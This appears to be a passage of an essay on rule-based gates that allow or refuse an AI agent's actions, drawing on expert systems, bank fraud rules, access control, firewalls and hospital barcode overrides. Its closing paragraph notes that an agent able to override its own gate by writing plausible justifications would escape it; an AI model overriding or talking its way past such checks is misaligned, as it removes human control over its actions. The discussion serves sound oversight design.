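Better maintenance helps only with situations that somebody has noticed. MYCIN, a medical system that linked symptoms to diseases and prescribed treatment, is a standard example of what happens in other situations. Bobrow and colleagues call it shallow because it had no model of how the body works, how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures. They add that such systems often include no description of the limits of their knowledge.

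That omission makes a rule base brittle. Suppose a laboratory has swapped two patients' samples. A doctor who knows this will disregard both results, even without a rule about swapped samples. A program that has only rules linking results to diseases can't use this information. It will recommend treatment based on the other patient's results, and nothing in the output will show that the case is unusual. Adding a rule about swapped samples fixes that case but doesn't help with the next one, such as a contaminated sample.

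About 20% of the orders that reached the factory were incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about these additions, because the factory couldn't build from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. When an order was incomplete, the factory built what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares.

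XCON had followed its rules on those orders, so a test comparing its output with the rules would have counted them as successes. The repair took less than a person-month and about 50 rules. After it, XCON configured an incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing.

The factory then asked for help with customers who bought many nearly identical machines and wanted them set up in a particular way. XCON's rules were designed for typical use. This time, the developers left most of the existing rules alone and added about 100 new ones. The new rules detect when a customer's requirement applies, change the working memory to satisfy it, and let the ordinary rules continue.

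These mistakes did less harm than they might have, because a supervisor at the factory examined XCON's diagrams before technicians built anything. A gate usually has no such reviewer, so if it wrongly refuses a payment at midnight, the payment doesn't go through.

### Was it worth it, and could it have been easier?

XCON was a success despite its maintenance troubles. Bobrow and colleagues call the cost of maintenance high but very worthwhile. Incorrect orders had caused long delays while customers waited for parts, and customers paid only once their machines worked. The technical editors became more productive and happier with their jobs because they could spend their time on the interesting problems. A large rule base can pay for itself for years if each correct answer is worth enough and the company keeps paying people to maintain it.

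Critics of production rules offered ways to reduce that burden. Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules, which Menzies lists among the methods for preserving existing knowledge during changes. The method attaches each exception to the rule it corrects and stores the case that prompted it. Suppose a general rule blocks payments over $500, and the first payment it wrongly blocks is the $1,400 rent. The owner adds an exception beneath the general rule, using a feature such as the landlord's account number to distinguish the rent from payments the rule was right to block. The software tests the exception only after the general rule matches, so the exception can't affect payments under $500.

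This deals with the hidden dependencies in XCON's cabinet rule, since an exception's place in the structure determines when it applies. But exceptions still accumulate. If two general rules both block the rent payment, such as one about large payments and one about accounts abroad, the owner has to add the landlord as an exception to each.

AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, a configurator for telephone equipment. Its developers described products and the constraints on them, and left it to the software to work out the consequences. One type of shelf has seven slots, which interface packs and monitoring packs share. If *d* is the number of interface packs and *m* the number of monitoring packs, the constraint is

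*d* ≤ 7 − *m*.

This constraint applies regardless of which other rules have already run. The software also checked the descriptions against each other and often flagged contradictions before anyone used the descriptions. Wright and colleagues say this checking made the product knowledge easier to maintain, but they built the system themselves and compare it with XCON only in general terms. The description language was deliberately limited and could not express negation, but they report no major problems from this while encoding AT&T's products.

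### What carries over to a gate

PROSE is closer to a gate than XCON is, because it could also check configurations that customers drew up themselves. A configuration with seven interface packs and one monitoring pack on the same shelf would fail the slot constraint. Checking a finished proposal takes much less knowledge than producing one. XCON had to work through about 1,000 steps, whereas a gate only has to check whether the next action is acceptable. A gate for a comparable job should therefore need fewer rules.

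The effects of a change are also easier to predict. Let *P* be the set of actions that some permit rule matches and *F* the set that some forbid rule matches. In a gate where everything needs a permit and any forbid overrides it, as in AWS's gateway, the allowed actions are

*A* = *P* ∖ *F*,

that is, everything in *P* that is not also in *F*. Adding a permit can never block an action that the gate used to allow, and adding a forbid can never let through one that it used to block. A tester who has just added a forbid can concentrate on new false blocks. Nobody could narrow the search like this after adding a rule to XCON, where one extra step could alter all the later ones.

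Stateful rules weaken this advantage. Suppose the assistant's owner adds a $1,500 daily cap on all payments, and later an exception to the per-payee limit so that the $1,400 rent can go through. On the first of the month, the rent uses up most of the daily cap, and the gate blocks a $120 payment to the electrician that it would have allowed the day before. Both rules work as written, and neither mentions the other. Maintaining a gate will become more like maintaining XCON as its rules depend more on shared history.

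Rule layers around learned agents need nearly as much updating to keep up with the world as expert systems did. Wright and colleagues point out that a configurator loses much of its usefulness if customers can't order new features through it, and that its maintainers don't control when those features arrive. A gate that refuses every tool it has no rule for has the same problem. If a company changes half its tools and suppliers in a year, someone has to revise the rules at about that pace, or the agent will be unable to do a growing share of its work.

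Complaints are a less reliable guide for a gate than they were for XCON. The people who built from XCON's diagrams could see both extra and missing parts. With a gate, users complain about false blocks but rarely notice when it lets through something it should have blocked, so an owner who changes rules only in response to complaints will mostly loosen them. Permission rules in large organisations have long been loosened in this way.

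Xerox's expert system Pride, which helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, suggests a way to make refusals less of a hindrance. Its developers accepted that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they attached advice to the constraints. One constraint required an idler roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drove it. If a design failed, the advice was to widen the idler or narrow the driver. If the advice didn't lead to an acceptable design, perhaps because no roller of that size was available, the program prompted the engineer for guidance, as Bobrow and colleagues describe. A gate can return similar advice with a refusal, as the one built by Sankar and colleagues did. But Pride worked alongside an engineer who could supply what the rules lacked, and many agents run unattended.

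## How many honest customers do fraud rules turn away?

Payment systems also have to allow or refuse actions without consulting a person. When a customer clicks "buy", a bank or shop has a fraction of a second to decide whether the customer is authorized to use the card. Most large banks and shops have long combined a learned model with written rules to make this decision.

### A score and a list of rules

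Vorobyev and Krivitskaya (2022), in *Reducing false positives in bank anti-fraud systems based on rule induction*, describe the system at a large Eastern European bank. A learned model gives each payment a risk score. A rule engine then makes the final decision by checking rules in order of priority, and a rule can use the score as one of its conditions. Each rule either blocks the payment or approves it, and an approval skips the rules further down. A short list might read:

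- If the score is below 10 and the customer has used this shop before, approve.
- If the score is above 95, refuse.
- If the amount is over $800 and the shop is in a different country from the card, refuse.
- If the card has made more than five purchases in the past hour, refuse.

Suppose a customer on holiday abroad buys a $900 camera, and the payment scores 40. The first two rules don't match, but the third refuses the payment, even though the score is far from the level for a refusal.

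Tests of amount and country go back to the late 1990s, when fraud systems relied almost entirely on rules. Limits on the number of purchases, known as velocity checks, are among the most common today. Stripe's guide *Payment fraud detection* calls such rules brittle, because a rule tuned to last month's attack might miss this month's. Stripe processes payments and sells a fraud product called Radar. Rules can also flag new kinds of honest buyer. AI shopping agents place orders in quick succession, which a rule-based system can mistake for a sign of a hijacked account, according to Signifyd's *How to Measure and Reduce Ecommerce False Declines*. Signifyd sells fraud decisions and reimburses merchants when it wrongly approves an order.

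Fraud investigators write most of these rules. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe the routine in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, drawing on their experience at Booking.com. An investigator who finds a fraud cancels the order or blocks the account, then writes a rule to catch similar attempts.

### Twenty honest refusals for each fraud

Fraud is rare, so even a small error rate on honest payments leads to many wrong refusals. Suppose that 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, and that a rule catches half of the fraud and refuses 1% of honest payments. Of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and 99,900 are honest. The rule stops 50 frauds and refuses 999 honest payments, or about 20 for each fraud it stops. Stripe uses the same fraud rate and the same error rate on honest payments but arrives at 10 to 1, which is right only if the system catches every fraud.

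Let *b* be the share of payments that are fraudulent (the base rate), *t* the share of fraud that the rule catches, and *f* the false-block rate. The rule's precision, meaning the share of its refusals that stop a fraud, is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

and the number of honest refusals per fraud stopped is

(1 − *b*)*f* / (*bt*).

In the example, precision is 50/1,049, or 4.8%.

A catch rate of one half is generous for hand-written rules. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) compared rules with a learned model on 3.5 million real transactions. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. When each method could flag 1% of honest payments, 13 rules hand-tuned by data scientists caught 15.8% of the fraud and the model caught 53.1%. If the rules performed the same way where 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, they would refuse 63 honest payments for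 each fraud they stopped.

In the data that Martins and colleagues used, however, 7% of transactions were fraudulent, and the same rules block slightly more fraudulent payments than honest ones. In Spain, only 17 card transactions in 100,000 are fraudulent, according to a Bank of Spain figure cited by the Spanish bank BBVA. The table shows how much the result depends on each of the three rates.

| Fraudulent payments | Honest payments refused | Fraud caught | Honest refusals per fraud stopped | Precision |
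|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 20 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 15.8% | 63 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.017% | 1% | 50% | 118 | 0.8% |
| 7% | 1% | 15.8% | 0.8 | 54% |

A second rule can make the ratio of honest refusals to frauds caught much worse, even if it is as good as the first. Suppose rule A refuses large payments and rule B refuses payments from abroad, and that each alone would catch 50 frauds and refuse 999 honest payments. Thieves who make large purchases abroad trigger both rules, so A already stops 40 of B's 50 frauds. Honest payments are less likely to trigger both, since one customer buys a sofa at home and another buys lunch on holiday, so A already refuses only 299 of B's 999 honest payments. Adding B to A therefore stops 10 more frauds and refuses 700 more honest payments.

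Adding B therefore stops 10 more frauds and refuses 700 more honest payments, or 70 for each extra fraud stopped. Together, the rules refuse 1,699 honest payments to stop 60 frauds, and precision falls from 4.8% to 3.4%. A report on rule B alone would still show 20 honest refusals per fraud. To measure what a rule adds, its owner has to count only the payments that no other rule would have refused.

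### What happened with real bank data

Vorobyev and Krivitskaya tried to reduce wrong refusals by generating better rules automatically. They took more than 20 million records from February 2021, identified which conditions in the bank's existing rules each payment had met, and trained decision trees on those conditions. Each path through a tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, so it can serve as a rule. Some of the new rules blocked fraud, while others released payments that the old rules would have wrongly blocked.

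In tests on recorded data, 800 generated rules had an average precision of about 49%. For half a year, the researchers refitted the trees every two weeks and put a few of the best rules into the bank's live system, where average precision was about 10%. At that precision, a blocking rule wrongly refuses nine transactions for every fraud it stops.

The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the recorded and live systems, such as the order of the rules and the dependencies between rules. XCON's maintainers struggled with similar dependencies. The test data may also have made the new rules look better than they were. It included the known frauds and false alarms, but other honest payments came only from the first minute of each hour, so a rule had far fewer chances to refuse one by mistake.

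Even a rule with 10% precision can save the bank money. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya put the cost of handling a blocked payment, including a call to the customer, at €1.50 to €5. Ten blocks therefore cost €15 to €50, and the rule saves money if the one fraud among them would have cost more than that. This calculation leaves out the effect on the nine honest customers whose payments were blocked.

*Solving the false positives problem in fraud prediction using automated feature engineering* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) studied false alarms at BBVA, using about 900 million transactions from three years. On a test set of 1.852 million transactions, the bank's existing system raised 289,124 false alarms and a new model raised 133,254, or 54% fewer. The two missed almost the same number of frauds. False alarms per fraud caught fell from 7.6 to 3.5.

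The existing system was itself a learned score, so the 54% doesn't measure what a bank gains by replacing rules. A second comparison is more useful because both models used the same learning method. A model that had only the details of the current payment raised 162,302 false alarms. One that also had the card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where it had been used, raised 53,592. Both caught about 88% of the fraud. With the history, a model can treat a $900 camera as unusual on one card and ordinary on another. A written rule could use history too, for instance by replacing the fixed $800 limit with five times the card's average payment.

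The version that reduced false alarms to 53,592 missed some large frauds, and its mistakes cost an estimated €678,000, compared with €445,000 for the existing system. Wedge and colleagues then gave more weight to large payments, which raised false alarms to 133,254 but cut the cost to €255,000.

The test covered only cards with at least one known fraud, so these rates don't apply to all of BBVA's customers. About 2.3% of the payments on the tested cards were fraudulent, compared with 0.014% in the full data. After the reweighting, even the new model flagged about 7% of the honest payments in the test.

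Some of the loss comes from choosing rules poorly rather than from using rules at all. Martins and colleagues also extracted rules from decision trees, again allowing at most 1% of honest payments to be flagged. Sets averaging three or four rules caught 38.2% of the fraud, more than twice as much as the 13 hand-tuned rules but less than the model's 53.1%. These results come from one private dataset, but they suggest that an owner can recover much of the lost usefulness while keeping a deterministic rule layer.

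### Money-laundering alerts

Money-laundering rules usually alert an investigator instead of refusing the payment, so false alerts mainly take up staff time. Financial institutions still rely mostly on rules for this work, according to *BlazingAML* (2026). The rules flag unusually large deposits, for example, or payments split up to stay below a reporting threshold. If the investigator still suspects laundering, the institution has to report it to the authorities.

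*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested a simple rule that flags any payment above a high amount, or any cross-border payment between banks in different locations. On 1.43 million benchmark transactions, the rule raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of the 1,697 laundering transactions, or about 285 false alerts for each correct one. If an investigator spent 10 minutes on each alert, finding one laundering transaction would take about 48 hours.

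A learned model raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, but it missed 1,633 laundering transactions. The crude rule caught eight times as many laundering transactions as the model, but raised about 2,000 times as many alerts. The comparison shows that precision alone is a poor reason to replace a rule. Because the alert counts differ so much, it doesn't show which method is better at finding laundering.

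Some trade-offs are less extreme. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the bank minds missing the other 20%.

### Figures from companies that sell a remedy

Most published figures on wrongly refused purchases, known as false declines, come from companies with something to sell. The estimates vary enormously:

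- Stripe's *How we built it* puts Radar's rate at 0.1% of legitimate payments.
- The Merchant Risk Council's 2017 survey, as Vorobyev and Krivitskaya report it, found that an online retailer refuses 2.6% of orders on average and that at least a tenth of those refusals are wrong. That is at least 0.26% of orders.
- Signifyd cites a global average of 1.51% of online sales from the research firm Datos Insights.
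- Signifyd also cites the Merchant Risk Council's 2026 survey, in which two-thirds of merchants put their own rate between 2% and 10% of orders.

The figures span a hundredfold range partly because some are percentages of payments and others are percentages of sales. Merchants are also estimating. According to Datos Insights, only 74% of American merchants and 61% of British ones track false declines as a performance measure.

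Wedge and colleagues state that only one in five transactions declared fraudulent is actually fraud, and that about one customer in six had a valid transaction declined in the past year. They took the first figure from a 2015 report by the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya repeat both figures and cite Wedge and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent sources for them.

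FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* reports that the highest-spending 20% of accounts accounted for roughly 75% of the value of wrongly declined purchases. But those customers also made 70% of all purchases by value, so per dollar spent, they lost only about 1.3 times as much to false declines as everyone else. FICO sells Falcon, a fraud score, and proposes a rule that stops banks from blocking high spenders whose Falcon score is low. The rule might be worthwhile, but the 75% figure is weak evidence for it.

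Signifyd also looked at customers who had at least three approved orders before a false decline. They placed 65% fewer orders afterwards, and 27% never came back. Some would have left anyway, but the figures suggest that a merchant loses more from a false decline than the refused order.

### A refused payment has no outcome

False declines are hard to count because refusing a payment removes the evidence of whether it was fraudulent. If a shop approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder eventually disputes it and the shop receives a chargeback, a forced refund. If the shop refuses the payment, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, and Tax and colleagues point out that the shop is then left with a suspicion, not a confirmed fraud.

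Merchants look for indirect signs that they blocked an honest customer, such as a complaint or a second attempt that succeeds without a chargeback. These signs miss customers who leave without complaining or trying again. The bank that Vorobyev and Krivitskaya studied contacts customers after a block, but some never respond. The study's formula counts these unresolved cases as alarms but not as false alarms. Suppose the bank blocks 100 payments, and customers confirm 60 as honest and 20 as fraudulent, leaving 20 unresolved. The reported share of false alarms is 60%, but the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

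Missing outcomes also harm the learned model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat describes a model that performed much worse when Stripe retrained it a year later by the same method. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but the main problem was that the previous model had been blocking payments, so the new data lacked those payments' outcomes. Similarly, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only suspicious claims can give an insurer the wrong picture of fraud, and recommends choosing some claims partly at random.

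The remedy for payments is to approve a small random sample of those the system would have refused. Manapat gives an example of a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe lets 5% of these, or 5,000, go through. If 4,000 are fraudulent and 1,000 honest, precision is 80%. Each sampled payment represents 20, so the full 100,000 would contain about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 honest payments. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, the model identifies 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

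The sample also gives the false-block rate, which could not be calculated without it. In Manapat's example, 890,000 honest payments fall below the threshold and about 20,000 fall above it, so the system would normally refuse 2.2% of honest payments.

Finding out how many honest customers are turned away would mean letting 4,000 frauds through. Manapat therefore suggests approving more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each approved payment then counts as 1/*p* payments in the estimates, where *p* was its probability of approval. If Stripe approves one in five payments with a certain score, each approved payment counts as five. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) adds that no live system can choose all its checks at random, because it would catch too little fraud in the meantime.

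Another option is to have analysts check a random sample of the system's automatic decisions. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated such audits on public datasets and let the system approve or block a group of payments automatically only when recent audits supported it. On one dataset, assuming that fraud patterns stayed the same, the system decided 84.4% of cases automatically, and analysts reviewed 24.1%, including some of the automatic decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many used up the time it was meant to save. Deng also proves that past outcomes can't guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how quickly fraud changes.

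As with fraud rules, the owner of a gate around an agent doesn't learn how blocked actions would have turned out, but has less freedom to let a sample through to check. The payment assistant's owner might let through one in twenty of the $30 payments that a rule would refuse. Doing the same for emails with a passport scan attached would be much harder to justify, since nobody can take the scan back.

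### Why rules accumulate, and why fraud teams want them

A missed fraud produces a chargeback for a specific amount that someone has to explain, so adding a rule is a natural response. The sales that the rule will block aren't recorded as anyone's loss, so nobody has a comparable reason to remove it later. At the bank Vorobyev and Krivitskaya studied, much of the analysts' effort went into reducing missed fraud, while the business units pressed for fewer blocked customers. Signifyd calls the resulting growth in rules "ruleset bloat", though it has an interest in making rules look bad.

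Many of the accumulated rules may add little. In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) looked for rules that two clients' fraud systems could do without. One system performed about as well with roughly half its original rules, and the other with roughly a fifth. Overlap like that between rules A and B could be part of the reason. The researchers also note that rules often perform worse over time as fraud changes, and can be costly to maintain.

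The strongest argument for keeping hand-written rules is speed. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya write that analysts can respond to a fraud pattern that changed only a few hours earlier, whereas a model needs a large set of labelled examples. Online businesses can retrain their models every day, according to Tax and colleagues, but labels take longer to arrive. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and Manapat describes waiting 60 days for disputes before using the data. Investigators can confirm only a limited number of cases sooner. Tax and colleagues therefore describe a rule as protection until the model can detect the new attack.

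A crude rule can also be quite precise during an attack, then lose that precision when the attack ends. Suppose thieves start using stolen cards to buy gift cards worth over $200, and a shop blocks all sales of gift cards above that value. On the first day, the rule refuses 40 fraudulent purchases and 60 honest ones. A month later the thieves have moved on, and the rule refuses one fraudulent purchase a day and the same 60 honest ones. Its precision has fallen from 40% to under 2%, although nobody has changed the rule.

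An expiry date would remove the rule unless someone could show that it was still needed. The thieves might then come back, since fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the defences still work. A shop could reduce that risk by still recording which payments match the expired rule, without refusing them. If those payments started to produce chargebacks again, the shop would see it and could switch the rule back on within hours.

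## What does access control show about rule growth and workarounds?

Access-control rules specify which people in an organisation may use which files, rooms and programs. An employee who can't open a file still has to finish the work that needs it, whereas a customer whose card is declined can shop elsewhere. Field studies of these rules describe what people did after a refusal, which payment data mostly don't show.

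### Lists, roles and attributes

*Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* (Sinclair and Smith, 2008) describes the basic model of access control as a table. Each row is a person, each column is a file or other resource, and each cell lists what that person may do with that resource. An access list is one column. It names everyone who may read or change a single file, so the file's owner can decide exactly who has access. The drawback is the number of entries. A company with 500 employees and 2,000 folders has a million cells, and when an accountant leaves, somebody has to delete her name from every list that includes it.

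A role groups permissions by job. Suppose 50 accountants each need access to the same 300 folders. Access lists would require 15,000 entries, whereas an "accountant" role requires 300 permissions and 50 assignments. Giving a new accountant access takes one assignment instead of 300 edits.

An attribute rule computes the permission from facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. Open Measure's *Role Explosion*, a dictionary entry, gives the example of a shop that sells alcohol only to customers aged 21 or over, which it can do without keeping a list of them. In a company, a rule might let staff open a record if their department and site match the record's. Someone who moves to another site gains access to the new site's records and loses access to the old site's as soon as the personnel database changes. AWS's rule about discounts for platinum customers is also an attribute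 rule.

### How roles multiply

In a basic role system, a person with two roles gets everything that either role allows. A clerk with "payroll" and "Leeds" roles could therefore open all payroll files and all Leeds files, when she should see only Leeds payroll files. To restrict her to those, her company has to create a combined role. A company with six kinds of job, five departments and four sites would need 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 roles to cover every combination.

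Exceptions that remove permissions multiply the roles again, because a role can only add permissions. If contractors mustn't see client lists, each role needs a second version for contractors. With *e* exceptions of this kind, the company may need up to 120 × 2ᵉ roles.

| What the roles have to distinguish | Roles needed |
|---|---|
| Job | 6 |
| Job and department | 30 |
| Job, department and site | 120 |
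| The same, with a version for contractors | 240 |
| The same, with a version for trainees | 480 |
| The same, with a version for staff who have a conflict of interest | 960 |

A company of 700 people would use only some of the 960 roles, but many of the roles it used would have a single holder, so most of the saving over access lists would be lost. Open Measure's entry reports that some organisations have more roles than people, though it gives no figures.

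Attribute rules avoid this multiplication. Six permit rules, one for each job, could compare the user's department and site with the record's, and three forbid rules could cover the exceptions. These nine rules would replace 960 roles, but there would still be 960 kinds of employee to test, and each new exception would still double that number. The rules also depend on accurate records: if nobody has recorded the clerk's move to Leeds, the gate will deny her access on her first day there.

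Working out the right roles is also hard. A company can interview its staff about what each job needs, but Sinclair and Smith found that where companies constantly reassign people, the answers are out of date before the interviews end. Using software to group people by the permissions they already have is faster, but if many accountants have kept access from earlier jobs, the software may wrongly include that access in the accountant role.

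Access rules are hard to write correctly even for small cases. Computer scientist Steve Crocker regularly asked trainee administrators to write file permissions for a simple business scenario. Sinclair and Smith report that every student produced a policy each year, but none of the policies did what he had asked.

### Firewall rules and their mistakes

A firewall allows or refuses each network connection according to a list of rules about its source, destination and service. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) analysed 37 rule sets that organisations were using on Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. The average set had 144 rules and the largest had 2,671.

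Wool measured the complexity of each set as

*RC* = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2.

The objects are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules can refer to, and *i* is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of connections that traffic can pass between. Complexity ranged from 30 to 8,521 and averaged 1,121.

He then checked each set for 12 well-known mistakes, such as letting any service into the network from outside. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the sets. The number of mistakes rose with complexity, roughly as

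mistakes ≈ ln(*RC*) + 1.5.

This predicts about six mistakes at a complexity of 100 and about eight at 1,000. All the rule sets with three or fewer mistakes had a complexity below 100, but two other sets below 100 had at least six.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, of which 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco ones. This time he looked for 36 mistakes that either vendor's customers could make. He also changed the complexity measure, because the old one gave too little weight to the number of network connections. For Check Point, the new measure *FC* multiplies the rules by the connections and then adds the objects. For Cisco, it counts the lines in the configuration file, minus 50 lines of standard text. The relation was similar:

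mistakes ≈ 8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10.

A rule set with a complexity of 1,000 should have about 14 of the 36 mistakes, and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22. Newer versions of the software didn't help.

Neither sample was random. The rule sets came from organisations that wanted an audit, and Wool co-founded the company that sells the auditing software. Part of the relation between the size of a rule set and its mistakes is also arithmetic, because he counted each kind of mistake once, however many rules contained it. A small chance of a mistake in each rule adds up over a large set, just as a small false-block rate adds up over a long task, so larger sets would have more kinds of mistake even if their administrators wrote each rule just as carefully.

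Wool looked only for rules that let too much through, so his figures don't measure how many legitimate connections the firewalls refused. But over 60% of the rule sets in the later study had a rule that let some source reach any destination with any service. Administrators may add such a rule when they can't work out which of several hundred rules is blocking a legitimate connection, because allowing everything is a quick way to restore it.

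### People locked out of their own work

In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who managed access to doors or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. They didn't interview the people whom the rules refused, so they would have heard only about false blocks that had reached an administrator, as several had. During one interview, the administrator got a call about an employee who was covering for someone in another department and couldn't log in to that person's computer. Another set up access changes in advance, so someone could be locked out if a manager forgot to report a change of plans. A third took calls at night from people who couldn't get into a laboratory.

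Bauer and colleagues trace many of these problems to a division of labour. The people who know what a rule should be usually can't edit it, and those who can edit it often don't know when it needs to change. Six of the administrators described staff changes that nobody had reported to them. One sent people to a folder's registered owner for permission, then learned that the owner had left the university.

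Some false blocks are deliberate. None of the administrators who implemented the rules liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. One gave every user a private folder and every project group a shared one. If two colleagues wanted a folder that the rest of their group couldn't see, he had to create it and remember that it existed. He called this "an administrative nightmare" and told people he might do it once but not five times. The requests could be reasonable, but he expected the exceptions to take too much of his time.

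Sinclair and Smith collected similar accounts from banks, hospitals and energy companies. One medical practitioner had to break policy to get an outside colleague's opinion on difficult images, because the approved software offered no efficient way to share them. The head of information security at a large corporation spent the first part of each day getting round policies that his own group had introduced. The accounts are anonymous because people who admit to breaking policy can get into trouble, and since they are anecdotes, they can't show how common such workarounds are.

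Larger studies suggest that the problem is common. In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) drew on 52 participants from four companies and concluded that current practice was "dysfunctional at best". In *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) studied the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company and pointed out that the people who make security decisions often don't see these problems.

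### Medicines that would not scan

Hospitals have better data because their software logs each time a nurse proceeds without a successful check. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the barcodes on its packaging and on the patient's wristband. The system compares them with the prescription and gives a warning if they don't match. The nurse can override the warning, or a failed scan, by entering a reason.

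Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals. Nurses overrode the check on the medicine in 10.3% of cases (31,772 of 307,698) and the check on the patient in 4.2% (6,035 of 142,203).

The causes were mostly ordinary practical problems. In 3,631 of the patient overrides, the wristband was missing or unreadable, often because it was torn or wet. Flat batteries and other equipment failures accounted for another 1,334. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. A pharmacy might also send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one.

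Koppel and colleagues identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. In one workaround, nurses scanned a spare copy of a patient's barcode away from the bed, for instance because the computer cart didn't fit into the room or the patient was asleep. This saved time, but the scan no longer confirmed which patient was getting the medicine. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone came to harm. They mostly blame the design of the technology and the way hospitals organise work, and conclude that more rules might not reduce workarounds.

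The system did catch mistakes. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently switched to a different medicine or patient in response to 23,828 warnings. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with some 37,800 overrides in the month of logs, or roughly 19 overrides for each mistake caught. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some overrides may have been mistakes. Since the wrong medicine can kill, a hospital could reasonably accept this ratio.

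These problems have persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study in which researchers watched 44 Norwegian nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients and saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, lists limited flexibility as a barrier but also includes reports that barcodes saved time compared with paper.

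### How strict rules lead to loose practice

Surplus permissions tend to build up because people complain about missing permissions but not about extra ones. Suppose each job in a company requires 40 permissions, and whenever someone changes jobs, an administrator adds the new 40 but removes only half of the old job's. After three moves, an employee has 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 permissions, and the 60 she doesn't need have never stopped her from doing anything.

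Permissions can be dangerous when people keep them after changing jobs or leaving. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Société Générale, a bank that reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank had not removed his earlier access. They also cite a study of 49 insider attacks, in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access.

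Some organisations grant broad access on purpose. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that any clinician who logged in could see any patient's data. They had found narrower limits too complex, and a wrong refusal could kill a patient. An oil refinery required a password to enter the control room, but the password was written on the door because anyone might need to shut down equipment in a fire.

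Staff may also move their work out of the system. According to a paper on file sharing that Schneier quotes in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, people who can't share files reliably will find other means, usually with less confidentiality and poorer records, and restrictive rules "may actually reduce the system's security". One security manager in finance told Sinclair and Smith that he insists on flexible, attractive applications because otherwise his users move the data into outside spreadsheets and web tools.

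A low false-block rate can therefore mean that the rules fit the work well or that administrators have stopped restricting much. If the payment assistant's owner gets tired of refusals and raises the daily cap from $500 to $50,000, the change will remove almost all false blocks but also most of the protection.

Unused permissions are one sign of excess access. Sinclair and Smith suggest letting auditors see when each person last used a permission. But an audit based on last use would also remove permissions that people need only in emergencies. Bauer and colleagues interviewed a laboratory manager who normally let only a few staff into a room full of expensive equipment, but would have trusted many more to go in and switch it off in a fire.

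### Override now, explain later

Break-glass access is meant for such emergencies. If a doctor tries to open the record of a patient she isn't treating, the system first blocks her, but it opens the record immediately if she confirms that she needs it and agrees to justify her decision to a reviewer later. A false block then delays her briefly instead of stopping the task, but the hospital relies on catching misuse afterwards rather than preventing it.

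The laboratory manager wanted something like this, with an alert as soon as anyone used it. An administrator at the same university had already built a rough version by putting keypads with an extra code on all the laboratory doors. If someone called at night and he couldn't come in, he could read out the code and change it the next day.

The barcode systems also let people proceed and explain, and the logs Koppel and colleagues studied suggest that overrides are hard to review once they become routine. The four hospitals had about 1,200 overrides a day. Spending one minute on each would take 630 hours a month, or about four full-time staff. Checking a random 5% would take 32 hours, but if 40 of the month's overrides had concealed dangerous mistakes, the reviewer could expect to find only two of them. The recorded reasons wouldn't have helped much either, because 77% of the medicine overrides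 were logged only as scanning failures, with nothing to show whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

Frequent overrides are still useful for finding faults. One of the hospital systems replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to the software and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds. If people override the same rule every day, its owner should probably change it.

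Break-glass access works better for actions that can be undone, since reviewing a $1,400 transfer the next morning won't bring the money back. It also relies on people knowing they will have to answer for an override. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any action, so an agent that could override its own gate would hardly be restricted by it. The decision to override has to stay with a person, as it does with the approval prompts many agents already use.

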